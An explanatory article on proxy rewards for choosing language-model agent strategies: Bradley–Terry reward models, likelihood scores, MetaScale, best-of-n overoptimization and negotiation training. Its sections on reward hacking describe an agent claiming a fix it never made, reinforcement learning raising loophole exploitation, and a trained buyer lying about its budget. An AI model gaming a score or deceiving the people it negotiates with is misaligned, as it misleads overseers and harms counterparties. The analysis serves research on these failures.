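# Learned preference models and likelihoods as proxy rewards for the strategies of language-model agents

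## What it means to score an agent's strategy with a proxy

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. It writes down a thought, runs a search or sends a message, reads what comes back and continues. Most tasks allow several approaches, and the agent's builders want it to take the one that works best. Often they can't find out in time which one that is, so they compute a score for each approach and act on the scores. The scores usually come either from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of texts or from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Either kind of score can be misleading, and how badly depends partly on how the builders use it.

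Suppose a software company asks an agent to keep a customer who has complained twice about failed data exports and has hinted at leaving. The agent drafts three plans. Plan A is to use the logs to find the cause of the failures, fix it, and then write to the customer. Plan B is to send an apology with a 20 percent discount right away. Plan C is to hand the case to a human account manager with a summary. The company cares about whether the customer renews the contract, but the renewal date is eight months away. It also can't try all three plans and compare the results, because it can't unsend an email.

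This difficulty is common in agent work. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that researchers who study mathematical reasoning can estimate the value of a step by restarting from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. An agent that has deleted a file, however, cannot go back and restart from the moment before. People could label each step by hand, but a trajectory may run to hundreds of actions and the labour is expensive. Scoring models trained for one domain also tend to do poorly in another.

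A *strategy* is a candidate way of doing a task. It can be as small as the next step or as large as plan A, and it can also be a prompt, a way of thinking or a research idea. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations on one task. The *policy* is the model that produces the text and actions, treated as a probability distribution. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, here the renewal. A *proxy reward* is a measurable score used in its place.

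*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a policy with the highest expected true reward. Nobody can compute that reward, so training maximizes the expected proxy reward in the hope that the true reward rises with it. The paper's proxies include reward models trained on comparisons, fixed rules such as a check of the final answer, and verdicts from a prompted language model.

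### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater may struggle to say whether plan A deserves a six or a seven, and still have no trouble saying that it beats plan B. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

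The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model on this assumption. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then train it on pairs in which a rater has chosen one response and rejected the other. The loss on each pair, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

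loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives plan A a score of 2.0 and plan B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that roughly three in four raters will prefer plan A. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46. The correction is also larger in that case, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.77 instead of 0.23. A model that gave both plans the same score would have a loss of 0.69 whichever plan the rater preferred.

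Adding 100 to both scores gives plan A 102.0 and plan B 100.8. The gap is still 1.2, so the preference probability and the loss don't change. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any quantity that depends only on the task leaves every preference probability unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary for each task. If the same reward model gives 3.1 to a plan for booking a flight, the training loss provides no basis for concluding that the flight plan is better than plan A, because an unknown part of the difference is the offset between the two tasks.

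In practice, the per-prompt offsets can carry some information about which prompts have good answers, even when a model's training loss does nothing to fix them. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled human-rated responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent that scored highest under each of six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the responses selected by raw score averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random pick. The study then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking intact, but the average quality of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

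A perfect selection would have averaged 3.73. Most of the shortfall, 0.36 to 0.48 points, came from how the scores divided places among prompts, and only about 0.04 to 0.06 points came from how they ordered responses within a prompt. In a separate experiment, a small model that also learned to match each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. A builder can ignore the arbitrary constant when comparing plans for one task, but not when pooling trajectories from many tasks and keeping the top scorers, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not train scores to be comparable across tasks.

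### Scores computed from likelihoods

The other family of proxies needs no preference labels at scoring time. A language model already assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of a whole text. Researchers have built at least four different scores on this, and it is easy to confuse them:

- Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, score an action by the log-probability of its own text, given the current situation and some worked examples.
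- Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let a model write out its reasoning and then score that reasoning by the probability, or log-probability, of a known correct answer coming next.
- Hao and colleagues also put the question "Is this reasoning step correct?" to the model and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.
- Oh and colleagues score an action by its log-probability under a model that has been through reinforcement learning, minus its log-probability under the reference policy, the model from which that training began.

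The first one measures how typical a strategy is. Plan B, the apology with a discount, resembles many customer-service emails, so it would probably score well whether or not it keeps customers. Length also distorts the score. A plan of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −14, and a plan of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has one of about −45, so the shorter plan scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, Hao and colleagues observed that the log-probability of an action was typically a useful guide when few steps remained but less reliable when the goal was far off, which is a problem for scoring long plans.

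The known-answer score is the most closely tied to correctness, but it requires a reference answer, and a question like how to keep this customer has none. The "Yes" score doesn't need one. It relies instead on the model's ability to recognize a mistake, which may be better than its ability to avoid one, though a model that overlooks an error while planning could overlook it again while checking.

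The log-probability ratio removes much of the score that a step would get just for being common. A stock phrase scores zero if both models give it a probability of 0.9, while a step whose probability training raised from 0.10 to 0.30 scores ln 3, about 1.1. Under idealized assumptions, the ratio is proportional to how much better a step is than the policy's average step, as judged by the reward used in training. If that reward is flawed, the ratio will reproduce the flaw.

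### Selecting with a score and training on it

A proxy reward has two uses. The less demanding one is selection. In *best-of-n*, the policy produces n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With the scores above, the company would carry out plan A. Selection can also work inside a longer search. Hao and colleagues build a tree of possible reasoning steps and use the scores to decide which branches to extend. In both cases the policy stays the same, and the system can only pick from what the policy proposes. As n grows, the pool is more likely to contain a candidate that wins because of an error in the score.

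The alternative is to train the policy to propose high-scoring strategies. Ackermann and colleagues have the policy write several responses to the same prompt, then update it so that responses scoring above the group's average become more probable and the others less probable. Subtracting the group's average also removes the arbitrary constant, since all the responses share a prompt. Over many updates, the policy can become very different from the original.

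This movement is a problem for the reward model. Raters compared responses from the initial policy, so the reward model has evidence behind it only for responses of roughly that kind, and its accuracy may fall as the policy changes. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving:

training objective = expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy, and it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically covers a much greater KL distance than best-of-n does, which is one reason to treat results from best-of-n selection as weak evidence about training. The penalty also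 limits what the policy can learn, and some recent training recipes omit it where the reward is a fixed rule.

### Inaccuracy, overoptimization and reward hacking

People often use "reward hacking" for any case in which a score and the real result disagree. It helps to keep three things apart.

A score is *inaccurate* if it ranks strategies wrongly, whether or not anything is optimized against it. A reward model that puts the worse plan first in a quarter of all pairs is inaccurate, but choosing plans with it may still be much better than choosing at random.

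In *overoptimization*, the proxy reward keeps rising as optimization pressure increases, while the true objective improves for a time and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy can earn high proxy reward on new tasks too, but that reward no longer tracks the true objective. Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

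*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns proxy reward through the proxy's errors rather than by serving the true objective. Researchers have found it hard to define formally. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It then shows that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. By that standard practically every useful proxy is hackable, so the definition cannot separate worrying proxies from the rest.

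*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a score as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation, the true objective is to minimize total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but when a policy optimizes average speed, the correlation breaks down and total commuting time becomes longer than under human driving.

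The correlation requirement excludes scores that nobody had reason to consider proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward, even though optimizing that score would lower the true reward. Results count as hacking only if they are worse than the base policy's, so merely mediocre results do not qualify. For best-of-n, the natural base policy is a single unselected draw, so hacking occurs when the selected candidate does worse on average than that draw.

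Other work defines reward hacking more loosely. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises proxy reward while lowering true reward, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes it as exploiting omissions or artifacts in a measured objective. The survey also cites a comparison on a tool-use benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning may make models more likely to exploit loopholes, but the comparison covers only one pair of models under one protocol.

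All of these definitions refer to a true reward, which experimenters cannot observe either. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, the proxy reward comes from GPT-5-mini acting as judge, and much of the true reward comes from the larger GPT-5. In one task, part of the true reward comes from judging the solution again with all commentary removed, so that persuasive remarks cannot sway the judge. These choices seem sensible, but the measured rate of hacking still depends on which independent measure the experimenters picked.

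In the customer example, a reward model that wrongly ranks plan B above plan A is inaccurate. If the company trains its agent on the score, and renewals rise for a month and then drop while the score keeps climbing, the company has overoptimized the score. If renewals drop because raters liked emails that reported a fix and the agent learned to write "we have fixed the fault" without fixing anything, the agent is hacking the reward.

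### Why preference labels can reward what looks good

That last failure begins with the labels. A rater who compares two emails sees only the emails, not the export system. Even a careful rater provides very little information, since each comparison records a single choice without the reasons for it. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, in which the rater prefers the one that admits uncertainty over a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. The reward model must infer this from other pairs, and it extrapolates where there are few similar ones.

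Judge models offer some evidence that a correct binary label can come from flawed reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare pairs of responses and explain their choices, and found that 20 to 30 percent of the correct choices came with flawed explanations. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer. The researchers measured flaws by similarity to human critiques, so the figure may include sound reasons that the humans did not mention. Even allowing for that, training a judge on labels alone would reward a fair amount of lucky guessing.

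Biased labels sometimes show up as a poor fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer A to B by log-odds of 1 (73 percent of the time) and B to C by the same margin, they must prefer A to C by log-odds of 2 (88 percent). If they prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three figures. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), raters who pay different amounts of attention to different comparisons will generally break this rule, and the best fit can then reverse the ranking they would have reached on reflection.

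However, this test does not detect a consistent bias. The same paper shows that a default preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits Bradley–Terry scores perfectly. Suppose plan A should score 0.5 higher than plan B on the merits, but the raters' habitual preference for warm, short emails adds 0.9 to plan B's score. The fitted scores will put plan B ahead by 0.4, and the fit will show no sign of a problem. More labels from the same raters would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove the bias.

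*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account of such failures, called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many qualities of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into one score. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score. A flawed evaluator may not distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one, or an email about a real repair from one about an imaginary repair. The score tends to reflect features that are easy to detect, such as length, a deferential tone or tidy formatting.

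Compression is the first of three forces in the hypothesis. The second is optimization, which pushes the policy towards the evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. For example, producing a confident tone is easier than finding a fault in the logs. The third is co-adaptation. When developers alternate between updating the policy and the evaluator, the two may end up with the same blind spots, and the policy learns to satisfy the evaluator as a goal separate from the task.

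The hypothesis offers an explanation for why a small bias in the labels can become a large one in a trained policy, and why the same surface features keep appearing. However, it is a framework from a survey, and it leaves some issues unresolved. It defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, but a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, so its gap is meaningful only when compared between responses to the same task. More importantly, every score that is a single number discards information, including the scores that work well. A builder who knows this still doesn't know which information is missing, or how far a policy can be optimized against the score before the missing information matters.

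## MetaScale: choosing a way of thinking with a reward model

MetaScale is a method for improving a language model's answers without retraining it. Given a question, the model drafts several ways of thinking about it, then answers the question many times, using one of them each time. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores every answer, and MetaScale selects the one with the highest score. Unlike best-of-n, it also uses the scores of early answers to decide which ways of thinking to try more often.

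In *MetaScale*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call a way of thinking a "meta-thought". It combines a mindset (a role or area of expertise) with a problem-solving strategy that suits it. In one of their examples, the task is to write a folk tune in a text notation for music. The mindset is that of a musician who knows composition, and the strategy is to start with a melody that has the character of a traditional tune. For the customer with the failed data exports, one meta-thought might be a support engineer who finds the fault before promising anything. Another might be an account manager who first asks what the customer needs this month.

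### How the search works

MetaScale gets its first meta-thoughts in two ways. It prompts the model to describe who would be likely to answer the question well and to outline how that person would approach it. It also looks up the eight most similar tasks in collections of past conversations, such as the ChatGPT logs in the WildChat dataset. The model extracts the pattern of thinking behind the answers to those tasks and adapts it to the new question.

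The search then repeats the following steps until it has used up a fixed budget of answers, at most 128 in the experiments:

1. Pick the meta-thought with the highest upper confidence bound, a number explained below.
2. Have the language model answer the question under that meta-thought.
3. Score the answer with the reward model and update the meta-thought's average score.
4. At regular intervals, show the language model the leading meta-thoughts, ask it for improved ones that combine them, and add these to the pool.

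The last step is a loose version of a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates from successful ones. Genetic algorithms usually splice or randomly alter their candidates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that doing this to the text of a meta-thought often produced nonsense, so they had the language model combine the meta-thoughts instead.

The rule in step 1 comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull spent on a promising machine is a pull not spent finding out about the others. The upper confidence bound settles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average:

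UCB(M) = μ(M) + β × √(ln t / N(M))

Here μ(M) is the average reward of the answers written under meta-thought M, N(M) is the number of times the search has tried M, and t is the total number of tries so far. The exploration weight β scales the bonus, which shrinks as the search tries M more often and grows slowly while it tries other meta-thoughts.

Suppose β is 1 and the search has made ten tries across three strategies:

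| Strategy | Average reward | Tries | Bonus | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Third | 0.4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

The second strategy is next, although the first has the better average. If the second strategy's new answer scores only 0.3, its average drops to 0.43 and its bound to 1.33. The third strategy now has the highest bound, 1.49, so it is next.

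This outcome depends on the units of the reward. If the reward model gave scores ten times as large, the averages would be 6, 5 and 4, while the bonuses would stay the same. The bounds would be 6.62, 6.07 and 5.07, and the search would keep using the first strategy. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so a β that works with one reward model may make the search explore too much or too little with another. Liu, Zhou and colleagues do not report the β they used. The arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect the comparison here, because all the strategies address the same question.

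There is also a mismatch between the rule and MetaScale's output. The upper confidence bound is meant to earn a high total over many tries, which favours strategies with a good average, but MetaScale returns only the single best answer. If one strategy's answers always score 0.6, and another's score 0.2 nine times in ten and 0.9 the tenth time, the rule will soon send most tries to the first, but the highest score would come from the second. Step 4 has a similar oddity, because it picks parents by their bounds and not by their averages. In the table above, the second strategy would be the first choice as a parent mainly because it has been tried only a few times.

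MetaScale depends on attempts being harmless. It can discard 127 of its 128 answers, but an agent that cannot undo its actions could use the method only to choose a plan, and the reward model would have to judge that plan before the agent carried it out.

### Where the reward model's preferences came from

MetaScale uses the open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They also tried seven other losses on a larger model. None achieved a higher average than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, although several came within half a point.

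Human annotators labelled only 13,930 of the original dataset's 81,973 pairs, or 17 percent. GPT-4 labelled 8,504. The other 59,539 were labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, which scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. For version 0.2, the team removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained on about 77,000. All the removed pairs had been labelled by ArmoRM, but ArmoRM still accounted for about 70 percent of the remaining labels.

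MetaScale's proxy reward therefore comes from a model that largely imitates another model's scores. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above answers from 70-billion-parameter ones, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues attributed to a bias in the scorer. They corrected for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores when choosing which pairs to include. The correction did not affect which answer in each pair was chosen as better, so any consistent preference in ArmoRM's choices within pairs would have passed into the new model's training data.

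The reward model was strong for its time, scoring 93.1 on RewardBench, but that score seems to overstate its quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that it averaged 69.1 over seven reward-model benchmarks, while two successors of the same size averaged 85.8 and 88.6. Repeating the MetaScale experiments with one of these successors could show how much the search depends on the quality of the reward model.

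### The gains, and how much 64 questions can show

The main experiments used GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions with ten options from 14 fields. Arena-Hard contains difficult requests from real users. It has no answer key, so GPT-4-Turbo compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is a win rate.

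The most demanding baseline was best-of-n with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer and the same reward model picks from up to 128 answers. With GPT-4o, MetaScale scored 93.14 on Arena-Hard, against 87.42 for the baseline, and 78.12 on MMLU-Pro, against 73.44. The two tied at 95.31 on GSM8K. With the Llama model, MetaScale led by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard and 4.7 on MMLU-Pro, and the two tied again on GSM8K.

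To save money, Liu, Zhou and colleagues drew only 64 items from each benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, MetaScale answered 50 of the 64 correctly (78.12 percent) and the baseline answered 47 (73.44 percent). Even if the two methods disagreed on only three questions, and MetaScale got all three right, three tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in four. If they disagreed on more questions, the evidence is weaker still. There is even less evidence that evolving the meta-thoughts helps, since without that step GPT-4o got one fewer question right on MMLU-Pro and one fewer on GSM8K, while the Llama model got one more right on GSM8K.

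The gap is larger on Arena-Hard, but the 95 percent intervals still overlap slightly, at 90.4 to 96.3 for MetaScale and 81.7 to 91.4 for the baseline. Also, a reward model trained mostly on other models' judgements chose the answers, and a language model then judged them. If both give higher scores to the same surface qualities, the win rate will rise without the answers becoming more useful. Length does not explain the gap with best-of-n, since MetaScale's answers averaged 699 tokens and best-of-n's averaged 681.

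MetaScale also reports results for GPT-4o on the full Arena-Hard set at several budgets, with and without *style control*. This statistical adjustment removes the effect of length and formatting on the judge's verdicts.

| GPT-4o with | Win rate | Win rate under style control |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no MetaScale | 77.9 | 71.0 |
| MetaScale, budget 8 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| MetaScale, budget 16 | 85.3 | 74.7 |
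| MetaScale, budget 32 | 86.9 | 76.7 |
| MetaScale, budget 64 | 88.2 | 78.8 |
| MetaScale, budget 128 | 89.0 | 80.1 |

After the adjustment, 9.1 of the 11.1 points gained remain at the full budget, but only 0.4 of 4.9 remain at a budget of eight. It seems that a small search mostly finds answers that are longer or better formatted, and that improving the content takes many more tries. MetaScale's answers averaged about 735 tokens at most budgets, compared with 594 for a single pass.

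Whether MetaScale beats o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, also depends on whether the scores control for style. With style control, MetaScale leads 80.1 to 79.2, though the intervals overlap. Without it, o1-mini leads 92.0 to 89.0.

The full-set results have no best-of-n baseline. They show that 128 scored attempts beat one attempt, which best-of-n might also achieve. Only the results on 64-item samples address whether choosing among ways of thinking adds anything to sampling and scoring. They suggest that it does on two benchmarks, but the samples are too small to settle the question. On those samples, best-of-n gained little or nothing at the highest budgets while MetaScale kept improving. This may be because meta-thoughts make the answers more varied. It may also be because taking the top score from a larger pool can select for the scorer's errors, though MetaScale's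 final step carries that risk too.

### Choosing a strategy without a reward model

If the benefit comes mainly from variety, a reward model may not be necessary. In *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 500 times each and grouped the solutions by approach. The most common approach typically accounted for more than twice as many solutions as all the others combined, so drawing more samples from such a model mostly repeats the same approach.

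When a model prefers one strategy, its error rate can fall or rise depending on which strategy it prefers. Suppose three strategies have error rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent. Using all three equally gives an average error rate of 40 percent. Picking them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, respectively, lowers the average to 28 percent, while picking them 10, 20 and 70 percent of the time raises it to 52 percent. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that shifting probability towards strategies with lower error rates never raises the expected error of a single solution.

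Their method, TTS-Uniform, insures against the bad case. The model lists possible strategies for the problem, and each one gets an equal share of the sampling budget. The method then measures how much the answers under each strategy disagree, using entropy:

e = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

where P(a) is the share of samples that ended in answer a. If seven of eight samples agree, the entropy is about 0.38. If the eight samples split evenly over four answers, it is about 1.39. TTS-Uniform discards the strategies with the highest entropy and takes a majority vote over the rest.

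On the 2025 AIME, this raised GPT-4o-mini's majority-vote accuracy with 32 samples from 3.3 to 23.3 percent, or from one to seven of the 30 problems. Most of the gain came from the equal budgets, since removing the entropy filter reduced the number solved by only one. With the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the same variant reached 70.0 percent, compared with 56.6 for ordinary voting and 66.6 for the best rival method. On AQuA, an easier set of algebra questions, the gains were between zero and 2.7 points.

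These tests have an answer key, so the scores don't depend on a model's preferences. The samples are small here too, but a rise from one to seven is harder to attribute to luck than a lead of three in 64. The method can't catch a strategy that leads to the same wrong answer every time, because that strategy has zero entropy and passes the filter. It also needs answers that can match exactly. Thirty-two drafts of an email to an unhappy customer would be 32 different answers, and a vote among them would be meaningless. MetaScale needs its reward model for tasks like this.

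When an answer key is available during training, a model can learn to choose a suitable method on its first try. In *SMART*, Liu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) let small models attempt mathematics problems by reasoning step by step, splitting the problem into parts, or writing a program. If an attempt failed, the model switched to another method. The researchers then trained the model to start with the method that had worked. On GSM8K, Gemma 7B reached 55.6 percent on the first attempt, compared with 40.4 percent for the best fixed method with worked examples. Qwen2 7B gained 3.5 points from a baseline of 81.9 percent.

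*Select-then-Solve* (2026) measured how much an agent could gain from a perfect choice among complete agent designs, not only among prompts. It compared six designs, from answering directly to planning and then executing the plan, across four leading models and ten benchmarks, in about 18,000 runs. The best design varied a great deal with the task. ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches, beat direct answering by 44 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Chain of thought lowered the score by 15 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Choosing the best design for each task would beat the best single design by 17.1 points on average.

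That last number is an upper bound, and probably too high, because it comes from picking a design that succeeded on each task after seeing the results. This counts lucky successes as well as good fit. If six designs each solved every task with probability one half, independently, at least one would succeed on 98 percent of tasks. The apparent gain over any single design would be 48 points, even though no design suited any task better than another.

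A small learned router captured only part of the difference. It uses a numerical representation of the task to pick a design before any attempt, and it averaged 53.1 percent, against 50.3 for the best single design and 47.6 without routing. Asking the models to pick worked only for GPT-5, and even there the router did better. The router chooses once and uses little compute, while MetaScale generates up to 128 answers per question. However, the router can only choose from a fixed set of designs.

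### Negotiation, scored by judges and by price

Strategy is harder to score in conversations with other parties because there is no answer key and the other side reacts. Researchers often study these conversations in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two agents with private goals talk to each other. A language model rates each agent on seven dimensions, including how far it got towards its goal, what happened to the relationship and whether it kept its secrets.

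*EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to choose the strategy. At each turn, an 8-billion-parameter model suggests a strategy in plain language, and an unchanged agent, such as GPT-4o, writes the message and may ignore the advice. After the conversation, GPT-4o reads the transcript and the final goal score and lists which suggestions were critical. Those suggestions get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and reinforcement learning makes the strategy model more likely to produce suggestions like the critical ones. EPO therefore uses a proxy reward for training, whereas MetaScale uses one only for selection.

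On the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, the average goal score rose from 6.27 out of 10 with plain prompting to 7.20 after reinforcement learning, and to 7.78 when the strategy model trained on conversations between two copies of the system. GPT-4o provided the training rewards, generated the dialogue on both sides and judged the results, so it's hard to know how much of the gain would remain with another judge. The improvement from training against copies also seems narrow, because the overall score, an average of all seven dimensions, was 3.58 both before and after it. The rise in the goal score should have lifted that average by 0.08, so the other six dimensions must have lost about 0.6 points in total.

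The same work includes two tests scored by the environment instead of a model. With GPT-4o as the agent, the trained strategy model raised the average reward from 61.9 to 68.1 in a simulated web shop and from 38.1 to 46.6 on household tasks of an unfamiliar kind. Most of the improvement came from training the strategy model to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning added 1.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. The advice is therefore useful by an independent measure, but the judged rewards seem to add much less in these tests than in the simulation that GPT-4o scored.

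Liu, Wang and colleagues usually gave the strategy model to both sides of a conversation. When only one side had it, that side could fall further short of its goal than its partner did, especially in competitive scenes. They suggest that the messages reveal the strategies and the partner exploits them.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, return to bandits and leave the language models untrained. Their agents choose at every turn from 12 written strategies, such as offering a small concession first or mirroring the other side's last move. The upper confidence bound assumes that a strategy's average reward stays put, which is reasonable when a model keeps answering the same question. A negotiating partner adapts, so the value of a strategy drifts. ALSO therefore picks strategies at random, with probabilities that favour high recent scores:

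S(k) ← 0.9 × S(k) + v(k), with the probability of strategy k proportional to exp(10 × S(k))

Here v(k) is the reward that a small neural network predicts for strategy k, given the conversation so far. The network learns during the conversation from scores that the model DeepSeek-V3.2 assigns after each turn. A lead of 0.1 in S makes a strategy about 2.7 times as likely, and the factor of 0.9 gives older evidence less weight.

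GPT-4o judged the finished conversations, and a different model guided the agents. On the hard scenarios the overall score was 3.53, against 3.02 with no strategies and 3.43 for the best rival method. Much of the improvement came from the relationship dimension. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues varied the model that scores each turn. The overall score was 3.78 with GPT-4o, which was also the final judge, 3.91 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 3.59 with the weakest choice. GPT-4o should have come first if the agents were only learning to score well with a particular judge. However, the agents may still have learned to satisfy preferences that all such judges share, and the experiment covered few conversations.

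Another of their tests expanded the menu from 12 strategies to 24 and then 48 by rewording the existing ones, and the overall score fell from 3.91 to 3.61 and then 3.29. The agents had too few turns to learn which strategies worked. MetaScale also has a fixed number of tries to divide among its growing pool of meta-thoughts, so evolving new ones can help only if they are better than the ones they displace.

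Price negotiation allows for a score with no judge at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller played by another copy of the original model. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

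R = (B − P) / |B − C|

With a budget of $56, a cost of $20 and a price of $30, the reward is 26/36, or 0.72. Walking away earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode with a reward of −1. When the cost exceeds the budget, any deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer should learn to walk away.

In the first 12 rounds of training updates, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply. For about the next eight rounds, they were so low that sellers kept walking away. The buyer then raised its offers a little and closed more deals. From about round 30 it lowered them again, but it kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90 percent of the feasible deals. On products it had not seen, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.013 for the untrained model and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the best of the other models. With GPT-5.4 as the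 seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than double the 0.182 GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. The trained buyer closed 75 percent of deals, and GPT-5.4 closed 91 percent.

A reward computed from a price doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but Liu, Chen and colleagues still had to guard against shortcuts. A language model playing the seller sometimes agrees to sell below cost, and a buyer in training could learn to provoke that mistake instead of bargaining. The environment therefore intercepts any seller message that breaks the cost limit.

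The formula also measures only money, so it does not discourage lying. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." This false statement closed the deal. A company that wanted an honest purchasing agent would have to penalize false claims, and detecting them in free conversation would probably require a model judge again.

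## Best-of-n experiments: when more candidates make the chosen one worse

MetaScale keeps the highest-scoring of up to 128 answers, and in a pool that large, the top answer may rank first because of a scoring error. If this becomes common enough as the pool grows, the chosen answer gets worse even though its score keeps improving.

### Gao and colleagues' gold reward model

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of the chosen responses at many values of n, and human judgement on that scale is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels.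 Finally, they drew n responses from a language model, kept the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

The proxy score of the winner kept rising with n, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original policy. The gain in gold score over a single unselected response followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

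best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

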